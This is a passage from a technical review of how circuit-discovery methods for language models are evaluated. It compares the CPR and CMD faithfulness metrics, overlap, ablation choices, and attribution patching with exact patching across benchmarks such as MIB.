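where both integrals run from 0 to 1. In practice, the researchers measure f at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and connect the points with straight lines.

These sizes are so unevenly spaced that large circuits dominate both areas. The circuit with half of the edges gets 40% of the weight, while the six circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer get about 7% in total. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing until they contain 10% of the edges and then match the model perfectly, while another's recover 90% at every size below the full network. Both methods would have a CMD of about 0.07. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with only 1–2% of the edges, and at those sizes the second method is far better.

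The weights also explain the scores of random circuits. On GPT-2, random circuits have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores a method would get if every circuit smaller than the full network recovered nothing.

### What makes the two areas disagree

For any value of f,

|1 − f| = (1 − f) + 2 · max(f − 1, 0)

If f is below 1, the last term is zero. If f is above 1, the right-hand side becomes (1 − f) + 2(f − 1), which equals f − 1. Integrating both sides over circuit size gives

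CMD = 1 − CPR + 2A

where A is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 wherever the curve is above 1. The identity also holds for the ten-point approximation, apart from an error of 0.001 because the smallest circuit has 0.1% of the edges.

If no circuit outperforms the full model, A is zero and CMD is 1 − CPR, so the two metrics rank methods identically. They can disagree only when A differs between methods. Suppose method P's circuits copy the model perfectly at every size, and every circuit from method Q except the full network has a faithfulness of 2. P has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Q has a CPR of 1.75 and a CMD of 0.75, so it ranks above P on CPR but below P on CMD.

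Two of MIB's methods can be used to check the identity directly, because their scores are never negative and so they produce the same circuits for both metrics. One of them, information flow routes (IFR), scores an edge by how similar the output of one component is to the input of the next. Its CPR and CMD add up to 1.00 in nine of the 11 combinations. In arithmetic they add up to 1.11, which means that some circuits outperformed the model. For Llama on IOI, the published figures are 0.09 and 0.83, which add up to 0.92. That sum is impossible for one set of circuits, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

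The other method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), trains a mask that removes as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. On the IOI task with GPT-2, it has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 0.97, so A is zero to two decimals. That CMD is within 0.01 of the best in the benchmark, but EAP-IG has a much higher CPR of 1.85. The lower CPR is not a failure of UGS, because a perfect copy of the model has a CPR of 1, and a method trained to produce one will score lower than methods whose circuits outperform the model.

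Circuits often outperform the full model, sometimes by a large margin. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. That circuit included components with strong negative effects as well as positive ones, so including harmful components does not always keep faithfulness near 1.

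One response is to cap faithfulness. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. The paper computed CPR after setting any faithfulness above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0. With this cap, a higher CPR always means a lower CMD, so the two measures cannot disagree about the same circuits. However, the cap also makes a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 count as a perfect copy of the model. In the paper's results, edge-level methods beat the corresponding component-level methods in all eight combinations of model and prompt type.

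### Same scores, different circuits

A method's scores can be positive, for edges that help with the task, or negative, for edges that hurt. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add edges to the circuit from the highest score to the lowest, so harmful edges come last. For CMD, they rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a strongly harmful edge is added early.

For any one set of circuits, CMD must be at least |1 − CPR|, because the average distance of f from 1 cannot be smaller than the distance of its average from 1. The table applies this bound to Llama-3.1 on the multiple-choice task. NAP is attribution patching on individual neurons instead of edges, and NAP-IG is its integrated-gradients version.

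| Method | CPR | Lowest CMD possible for those circuits | Reported CMD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| IFR | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| NAP | 1.69 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

NAP-IG has the best CPR, but its CMD is more than three times EAP's. The two NAP-IG scores behind this apparent reversal come from different circuits, because circuits with a CPR of 1.87 must have a CMD of at least 0.87, and the reported CMD is 0.33. On the circuits with the best CPR, NAP-IG's CMD would have been even worse than random selection's.

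This is not a rank reversal by the strict definition, because the way of building circuits changed along with the metric. The difference still matters to anyone choosing a method from the benchmark's two leaderboards. NAP-IG's scores are good at picking out neurons that help Llama answer these questions, while EAP's scores are better for building a copy of the model. The gaps are large, but the test has only 50 questions and the benchmark gives no error bars.

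The same edge scores can give excellent results on both CPR and CMD. For Gemma on the IOI task, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. Taking the most helpful edges first produces circuits that recover, on average over circuit sizes, more than three times the full model's logit difference. Ranking edges by absolute score instead produces circuits that match the full model's logit difference almost exactly.

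### Does CMD penalize finding harmful components?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to this use of absolute values. A method that correctly identifies a harmful edge gives it a large negative score. CMD's selection rule then adds the edge to the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's performance and raises the CMD. They call the metric flawed for this reason and report their CMD results only in an appendix.

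GIM's advantage over other circuit-finding methods depends on whether they are scored by CPR, where higher is better, or CMD, where lower is better. GIM changes how EAP computes gradients. Attention weights always sum to 1, so reducing the weight on one word raises the weights on the others. If those words carry similar information, the output hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero, even though suppressing attention to all of them would have a large effect. GIM therefore computes the gradient with artificially evened-out attention weights, and it makes two other corrections. Its average CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but both methods have an average CMD of 0.07. On Llama's multiple-choice task, GIM has a better CPR than EAP (1.65 versus 1.00) but a worse CMD (0.21 versus 0.09).

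Small invented cases can test the objection. Suppose a network has three edges whose effects add up, and ablating all of them gives an output of zero. One method scores every edge exactly. Another scores the two helpful edges exactly but gives the harmful one a score of 0. Both methods add edges in order of absolute score.

| True effects | Method | Order of adding edges | f after each edge | Average distance from 1 |
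|---|---|---|---|---:|
| +3, +3, −4 | Exact | −4, +3, +3 | −2, −0.5, 1 | 1.50 |
| +3, +3, −4 | Misses the harmful edge | +3, +3, −4 | 1.5, 3, 1 | 0.83 |
| +4, −3, +1 | Exact | +4, −3, +1 | 2, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 |
| +4, −3, +1 | Misses the harmful edge | +4, +1, −3 | 2, 2.5, 1 | 0.83 |

In the first network, the exact method does worse than the one that missed the harmful edge, as Edin and colleagues say, but in the second it does better. Finding a harmful edge worsens a method's CMD when the edge enters the circuit before the helpful edges it offsets. If those edges are already in the circuit, adding the harmful edge brings the circuit closer to the model.

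The problem is therefore mostly the selection rule. In the first network, adding the edges in the order +3, −4, +3 gives an average distance of 0.67, which is better than either method achieved. Measuring the distance from 1 is still reasonable if the goal is to copy the network's behavior. The exact method has no advantage on CPR in either network, because both methods put the harmful edge last when they select by signed score. A method's CPR falls when it scores a harmful edge as helpful.

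Mueller and colleagues still have a good reason to keep both metrics, because finding the parts of a model that help with a task is a different goal from explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes. So a higher CPR score is no evidence that a method explains the model better.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition based on MIB, tested whether new methods would rank the same on both metrics. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the best of them.

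P-Ens averages the scores of three versions of EAP. S-Ens trains a mask starting from EAP-IG scores, and Hybrid-Ens averages all four sets of scores. Another team's entry, labelled "stable edges" in the table, drops edges whose scores change sign when the training examples are resampled. It fills a fixed share of the circuit with helpful edges and chooses the rest by absolute score, which avoids some of the problems in the invented networks. IPE scores whole paths from input to output. Each table cell gives the CMD, then the CPR.

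| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P-Ens | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| S-Ens | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Stable edges | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| IPE | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method appears to depend on the metric. On GPT-2, the two methods with the highest CPR have the worst CMD. Kendall's tau between the metrics is −0.6, with six discordant pairs, four ties and no concordant pairs, but the discordant pairs differ in CMD by only 0.01 in rounded figures and are better described as ties. On Qwen, tau is 0.2 for IOI, where IPE is far behind on both metrics, and 0.5 for the four methods with both scores on multiple choice.

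CPR and CMD conflict most on Llama's multiple-choice task. On the same hidden test questions, the stable-edges method had a CPR of 1.22 and a CMD of 0.45, while EAP had a CPR of 1.06 and a much better CMD of 0.12. With 50 questions, the CPR gap could easily be noise, but the CMD gap is probably too large for that.

Like MIB, the competition also used different circuits for the two metrics. If the circuits had been the same, the stable-edges method's CPR of 1.89 on GPT-2 would require a CMD of at least 0.89, but the reported CMD is 0.02. Publishing both metrics for both sets of circuits would separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the selection rule, and would require no new attribution scores.

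### Overlap with another circuit

Researchers use overlap to compare a circuit with a reference and to investigate whether a model solves two tasks with the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues tested how well overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts faithfulness.

They used nine tasks on GPT-2 Small, some closely related, such as naming a capital's country and naming a country's capital. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. Then they ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness relative to that of the task's own circuit.

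Overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed.

Moderate component overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to how well each works on the other's task. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for hypernymy (naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds) have an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has only 0.2 on hypernymy. The circuits for two variants of a number-comparison task have a similar overlap, 0.64, and each works well on the other's task.

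Overlap is symmetric, so it cannot represent a difference between the two directions. If a circuit with 10 components lies entirely inside one with 17, their overlap is 10/17, or 0.59, whichever circuit is compared with the other, even though only the smaller one is missing components that the other has. Hanna and colleagues give a similar explanation, pointing out that the hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others. Overlap also counts every edge equally, although a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, are often essential.

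Overlap gives both directions the same value and so does not rank them, which means these results are not a rank reversal. They do show that two metrics can correlate highly across a wide range of cases while one of them has large errors in the cases where a researcher most needs it.

Overlap may still detect something that faithfulness misses. If two components are interchangeable, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test for this by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. They call the share of behaviour that remains completeness, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The circuit with only one of the two components scores 1 on both, because the component it omits can still produce the behaviour.

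The two measures agreed in Arora and colleagues' experiments. On matching verbs to their subjects, a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B scored nearly perfectly on both. But completeness is easier to satisfy. Mueller and colleagues point out that ablating only part of a circuit can destroy the behaviour, so a completeness score near 0 does not prove that the circuit contains every relevant component.

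### Changing what replaces the missing parts

All these faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what to put in their place, such as zeros, an average or the signal from another input
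- whether to do this at every word position or only at some
- whether to start from the original prompt and corrupt it, or from a corrupted prompt and restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven well-known circuit studies used seven different combinations of testing choices. Miller and colleagues retested published circuits and found that their scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the test. The original study of one of these, the IOI circuit in GPT-2, defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole components.

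Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. In MIB's version of IOI, the counterfactual sentence keeps Mary and John in their original places, so the ablated edges still supply both names. The circuit only has to carry information about which name is repeated. If the counterfactual sentence used entirely different names, the circuit would also have to carry the names themselves. If the ablated edges were set to zero, it might even have to supply the general grammatical processing that every sentence needs, so a circuit that does well with MIB's counterfactuals can do badly with zero ablation.

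The direction of the intervention matters for a similar reason. If researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit, information from the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If they instead start from a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components, the restored information can also travel through edges outside the circuit. The second test is therefore easier for a circuit with missing edges to pass.

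By contrast, the choice of scale need not change how circuits rank. Miller and colleagues' measure for the IOI circuit divides the circuit's logit difference by the full network's, without subtracting the value for the fully ablated network. In the earlier example, where the logit difference was 2 for the circuit and 3 for the full network, this gives 67% instead of 80%. Both percentages rise with the circuit's logit difference, so they rank circuits in the same order as long as researchers average over prompts before dividing.

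A score that changes with the ablation does not by itself imply that the ranking changes, since all circuits could rise or fall together. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the ranking directly. They took published circuits for four language-model tasks and swapped some of their parts for outside ones, which produced many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit in two ways. The first was faithfulness, measured by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's under one of three ablations. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, always with signals from other prompts in place of the missing ones. (For one task, they checked whether the answer was correct instead.)

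The table shows how often the two scores rank a pair of edited circuits in opposite orders. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a range such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In Docstring, it completes Python documentation, and in Acronym, it predicts an acronym's letters.

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
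| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For Greater-Than, Kendall's tau can be as high as 0.91 with a conflict rate of 4.4%, but is at most −0.07 with a rate of 53.4%. Faithfulness was therefore useless for predicting which circuit would do better on the answer test when signals were replaced with zeros. In the conflicting pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on that test. No single ablation was the worst for every task. For IOI, replacing signals with averages caused more conflicts than replacing them with zeros.

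Geng and colleagues interpret the conflicts as faithfulness scoring worse circuits higher. That interpretation is too strong for the columns with averages and zeros, because the answer test is itself an ablation test. A conflict there shows that two ablations rank the circuits differently, and calling one circuit worse assumes that signals from other prompts are the right replacement. There are good arguments for that assumption, since zeros can push a network far outside its normal range, but the experiment does not establish it.

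The first column is a fairer test because both scores use the same kind of ablation. Some of its conflicts are probably noise. When an edited circuit ranked above the published one on faithfulness for IOI or Greater-Than, it was worse by an average of 0.33 points, or one answer in the 300 trials per circuit. But across the four tasks, the two scores ranked 333 pairs of edited circuits in opposite orders with a difference of at least 5 points, which noise is less likely to explain.

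Conflicts were more common among circuits that researchers would find in practice. Among circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and two other discovery methods, the conflict rate was between 13.2% and 24.4%, even with signals from other prompts. Someone who uses faithfulness to choose between two circuits for the same task will therefore fairly often pick the one that matches the model's answers less well. These rates do not show that the ranking of the methods would change, because each comparison was between two circuits of equal size from the same method.

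## When does attribution patching beat exact patching?

Exact patching measures how much a model's output changes when one edge carries the wrong signal, and attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient. More accurate scores don't always lead to better circuits. Exact patching does better in some comparisons and attribution patching in others, and on one test exact patching does worse than random scores.

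### From a swap to a slope

Let e be the signal an edge carries on the original prompt, e′ the signal it carries on the counterfactual prompt, and m the measure of task behaviour, such as a logit difference. Exact patching replaces e with e′ and records m(e′) − m(e). A Taylor expansion around e gives

m(e′) = m(e) + (e′ − e)ᵀ ∇m(e) + higher-order terms

Attribution patching drops the higher-order terms, so its estimate of the change is

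m(e′) − m(e) ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ ∇m(e)

Syed and colleagues explain that one backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. A component's input is the sum of the signals on its incoming edges, so a small change has the same effect whichever edge it arrives by. The gradient for an edge is therefore the gradient for the input of the component it leads to, which an ordinary backward pass computes.

Attribution patching's estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the signal. Edin and colleagues give a small example of a nonlinear response, in which attention multiplies a query and a key that both depend on the same signal. If the signal is 3 and the two weights are 4 and 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Replacing the signal with 0 lowers the product by 180, but the slope at 3 is 120, so the estimated drop is 3 × 120 = 360.

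Attribution patching can also underestimate an edge's effect when the response is flat. Suppose the output equals the signal up to a ceiling of 1, and patching an edge lowers the signal from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this first-order estimate as unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero.

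The extreme case is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original model's. When nothing is patched, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is zero for every edge and attribution patching cannot rank the edges.

EAP-IG repairs the flat case by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts. With x and x′ for the embeddings (the numerical form in which the prompts enter the model) and S for the number of steps, the score of an edge is

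(e′ − e)ᵀ · (1/S) Σₛ ∇m(x′ + (s/S)(x − x′)), for s = 1, …, S

In the example with the ceiling, five steps put the signal at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other four values, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With more steps, the score approaches the true change of −1. Blending also makes KL divergence usable, because the blended inputs are away from its minimum. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that this version, EAP-IG-KL, needs no task-specific measure.

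Hanna and colleagues varied the number of EAP-IG steps on three tasks. Two steps still gave an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than, but three or more gave about equally faithful circuits. They also tried averaging only the slopes on the original and counterfactual prompts. EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement.

### How an inaccurate score can give a better circuit

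EAP-IG differs from EAP in more than accuracy. If only one edge's signal moved along the path, the average slope times the change in that signal would equal the edge's exact effect. But blending the prompts moves every signal at once, so EAP-IG measures each edge's slope while the rest of the network is partly corrupted, and a faithfulness test also corrupts most of the network.

Two invented networks illustrate the difference. Each has three parts, a, b and c, whose signals all fall to 0 on the counterfactual prompt. In the backup network, the output is the larger of a and b, plus c, with a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.2. In the ceiling network, the output is the sum of a and b, capped at 1, plus c, with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2. The table gives the drop in output that each method assigns to each part.

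| Network | Part | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG, many steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backup | a | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Backup | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ceiling | a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling | b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling | c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the backup network, EAP's score for part a is ten times the exact effect. But a circuit limited to one part should still contain a, because a alone recovers 83% of the output. Exact patching would choose c, which recovers 17%. It underrates a because removing a completely activates the backup, which hides most of a's contribution. EAP avoids this problem because its score is based on the slope, which describes a change too small to activate the backup.

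In the ceiling network, exact patching and EAP both select c, and only EAP-IG assigns credit to the parts that can replace each other. So an estimate can beat exact patching even when the exact measurements have no noise or error, but only if the network's parts interact in the right way.

### Recovering circuits that people found

Attribution patching's best-known win is over automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which uses exact interventions but, unlike exact patching, does not score edges separately. ACDC works backwards through the network from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently deleting the edge if the measure changes by less than a threshold. It therefore tests each later edge in a network that already lacks the deleted ones.

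Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which earlier studies had proposed circuits: IOI (the "Mary and John" sentences), Greater-Than and Docstring. EAP was best at recovering those circuits on two of the tasks, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence. Plain exact patching took too much compute on GPT-2 Small, so they ran it only on Docstring, which uses a small four-layer model. Their overall result therefore favors EAP over ACDC, but it is weak evidence about how EAP compares with exact scores for single edges.

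On Docstring, Syed and colleagues also plotted the EAP scores against the exact ones. The fit was poor, with an R² of 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. The slope doesn't show this, because the two sets of scores are almost equally spread out. The slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio here is about 1.02, and the correlation alone would produce a slope near one half.

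EAP overestimated some individual edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the signal on several of these outliers from its original to its corrupted value, the response curved away from EAP's linear estimate. All of these edges came from the model's embeddings, and they suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings, which EAP-IG also uses, is an abnormal input for the network.

EAP can recover a circuit well despite a poor fit because the ROC curve depends only on whether circuit edges rank above the others. Errors in the size of the scores don't affect recovery as long as the edges stay on the right side of the cut-off. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had an EAP score beyond ±0.25.

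Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits are imperfect, but this alone would not favour EAP, because labelling errors unrelated to the scores pull every method's area towards 0.5 and leave the order unchanged on average. To reverse the order, the reference would have to differ from the model in a way that hurts one method in particular. This may happen to ACDC because, when two edges can replace each other, it deletes one and then has to keep the other. The published IOI circuit includes backup heads, so ACDC is penalised for deleting edges that a working circuit doesn't need.

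Exact interventions still helped on Docstring, where running ACDC on the subgraph that EAP had selected gave better recovery than EAP alone.

Recovering most of a human-found circuit's components also did not guarantee faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the human-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

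### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues ran the missing direct comparison by scoring every edge of GPT-2 Small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks. They then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. Starting from the output, they repeatedly added the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into the circuit.

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
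|---|---|
| IOI | Exact patching soon exceeds 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG also exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits; exact patching has no clear lead |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size; exact patching has no clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP recovers nothing below 1,000 edges; the other methods avoid this failure |
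| Hypernymy | EAP-IG-KL is fully faithful by 2,000 edges and EAP about half; exact patching does not match EAP-IG-KL |

EAP fails on subject–verb agreement because it gives a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which most other components need to work. Many of the attention heads it selects have no incoming edges in the circuit. Removing these heads left its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

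Hypernymy is the clearest case here of an approximation beating exact patching, but Hanna and colleagues warn that the winning circuit may owe its high score to leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance. On IOI, exact patching had its large lead when the methods scored edges with the logit difference, but not when they used KL divergence.

These experiments also show that the accuracy of the scores is distinct from the quality of the circuits. EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, always higher than EAP's. But EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one when measured by Kendall's tau on absolute scores. The two methods' errors were about the same size on average. EAP-IG's circuits were still at least as faithful as EAP's.

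The two correlations disagree because they weight edges differently. Kendall's tau counts every pair of edges equally, and about 98% of pairs contain no edge from the top 1%. Pearson correlation gives more weight to edges with extreme scores. A circuit of a few hundred edges depends almost entirely on the top 1%. When Hanna and colleagues compared only the top-ranked edges, EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching for roughly the first 50 but not generally beyond that. Its ranking is more accurate for the most important edges, at the expense of accuracy on the rest.

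### The reversal on Qwen

Mueller and colleagues include exact patching for only three combinations of model and task in MIB, because they left out methods that took more than a week. Each cell in the table gives CPR (higher is better) and then CMD (lower is better). UGS trains a mask over all edges together.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
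| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |

On GPT-2, exact patching has the best CPR and CMD in the table. Its tiny lead on CMD is compatible with the much larger lead that Hanna and colleagues found on the same task, because CMD gives small circuits very little weight. A faithfulness gap of 0.2 in every circuit with 5% of the edges or fewer would change CMD by only about 0.014.

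On Qwen's version of IOI, exact patching does much better than EAP on CPR and much worse on CMD, where lower is better. The scores are nearly the same on a private test set, whose names and objects do not occur in the public one. There, exact patching scores 1.20 on CPR and 0.48 on CMD, while EAP scores 0.27 and 0.15. Chance variation among the test sentences therefore cannot explain the reversal. The private test does not show whether scoring the edges again would produce the same circuits.

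On multiple choice, the methods tie on CPR, and exact patching again does much worse on CMD. That test has only 50 questions, but the private set, with another 50, gives a similar result: a CMD of 0.35 for exact patching and 0.12 for attribution patching.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's poor results. They used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and it scores each edge independently, so its scores may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

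### Signed and absolute selection

MIB builds its CPR circuits from signed scores and its CMD circuits from absolute scores, so the Qwen case is not a strict reversal. EAP's signed circuits have a CPR of 0.26, so their CMD must be at least 0.74. The reported CMD of 0.15 comes from EAP's absolute-score circuits. Exact patching's signed circuits could have a CMD as low as 0.21, so exact patching may lead on both metrics for signed circuits. On the absolute-score circuits, EAP leads on CMD, and the order on CPR is unknown.

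EAP's scores on Qwen seem to have useful magnitudes but at least one seriously wrong sign. Its CPR is almost exactly 0.25, the value a method gets when every circuit short of the full network recovers nothing. A single wrong sign could cause this. If the network cannot do the task without a certain edge and EAP scores that edge as strongly harmful, signed selection adds it last, while absolute selection adds it early. A slope has the wrong sign whenever the output first rises and then falls as the signal moves towards its corrupted value. EAP-IG averages slopes along that path, and its CPR on the same task is 1.63.

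The edge-selection rule does not explain why exact patching does badly on CMD. Ranking edges by absolute score can penalize a method for finding harmful edges, but exact patching scored well under the same rule on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02.

Exact patching's CMD of 0.49 on Qwen is too high to be explained by a few missing edges in a small circuit, because circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges carry most of the weight in CMD. Even if all the smaller circuits recovered nothing, those two would have to be off by an average of about 0.57. That means they recover only around 43% of the model's behaviour, overshoot to around 157%, or do some mixture of the two.

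### Too few examples, or edges scored one at a time?

Using fewer examples makes the scores noisier. Noise can raise irrelevant edges in the ranking, but it would seldom push an edge with a large effect into the bottom half, which a 50% circuit leaves out. The multiple-choice result is also hard to explain by a difference in the number of examples. That task has only 110 training questions, compared with 10,000 training sentences for IOI, so EAP's possible advantage in examples is much smaller. Yet the gap in CMD is nearly as large, at 0.29 compared with 0.34 for IOI.

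The independent scoring of edges is a more promising explanation, but EAP also scores edges independently. Independent scoring could therefore explain the difference only in a case like the backup network, where removing a signal completely brings in a substitute but changing it slightly does not. Exact patching could then rank the edges with hidden effects so low that even a large circuit would leave them all out.

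Comparing UGS with exact patching supports this explanation. On Qwen, UGS beats exact patching on CMD by 0.03 to 0.49 for IOI and by 0.20 to 0.36 for multiple choice, while on GPT-2 the two methods are nearly tied. GIM, the gradient method that Edin and colleagues designed to estimate joint effects, shows a similar pattern on CPR, beating exact patching by 2.02 to 1.21 and by 2.47 to 0.85 on Qwen and losing by 2.24 to 2.30 on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues doubt the explanation because UGS evaluates many edges at once and still is not the best method overall, but the comparison with exact patching is more relevant.

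Edin and colleagues also measured such interactions directly. In Llama-3.2 1B, they looked for groups of attention scores (the values that determine how much weight each word gets) that appeared able to compensate for one another. Removing a group's two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The average number of such cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across the models and datasets they tested. But this compensation also makes the gradient vanish, as in the ceiling network, so it can explain why GIM beats exact patching but not why plain EAP does.

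Results from a variant of EAP-IG count against the explanation. The variant blends internal activations one layer at a time instead of blending the prompts, so the other layers aren't corrupted separately. This makes it closer to exact patching, and backups in later layers should distort its scores in much the same way. On Qwen, however, it has a CMD of 0.01 on IOI and 0.05 on multiple choice. Interactions probably contribute to exact patching's failure on Qwen, but these results don't rule out a fault in how that run was set up.

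### Worse than random on a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four attention heads each, to carry out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because its circuit is known, errors in a reference circuit found by people cannot explain the results on this model.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.30 |
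| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG, blended layer by layer | 0.81 |

Random scores should average 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests that this test can be off by several hundredths. An error of that size is much too small to explain the gap between exact patching's 0.28 and EAP's 0.73. Reversing exact patching's ranking would give 0.72, almost as good as EAP.

Noise from using too few examples would move the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. Compute is also not much of a constraint on a model this small. The network has about 1,100 edges, using the counting method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 Small, so exact patching takes about 1,100 runs of the model for each pair of prompts.

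Scoring edges one at a time does not easily explain the result either. If two edges in the circuit can replace each other, their exact scores may fall to zero, but they would rank below edges outside the circuit only if the outside edges had some effect. This model was trained with strict interchange intervention training, which discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Exact interventions should therefore do well on it.

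A ranking by signed score could put circuit edges at the bottom if patching them mostly improved the measured output, or if the methods used different sign conventions. A sign error throughout the benchmark's code is unlikely, because exact patching's signed scores gave the best CPR in the GPT-2 comparison. None of the proposed explanations accounts for the 0.28, which is too anomalous to be evidence that exact patching finds circuits poorly.

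### Better circuits from altered gradients

Work since MIB has improved on attribution patching mostly by changing the gradient. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through the network by fixed rules. Arora and colleagues' implementation treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of each neuron's activation function as constants, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. On subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, it beat integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues also found it was the best attribution method on MIB.

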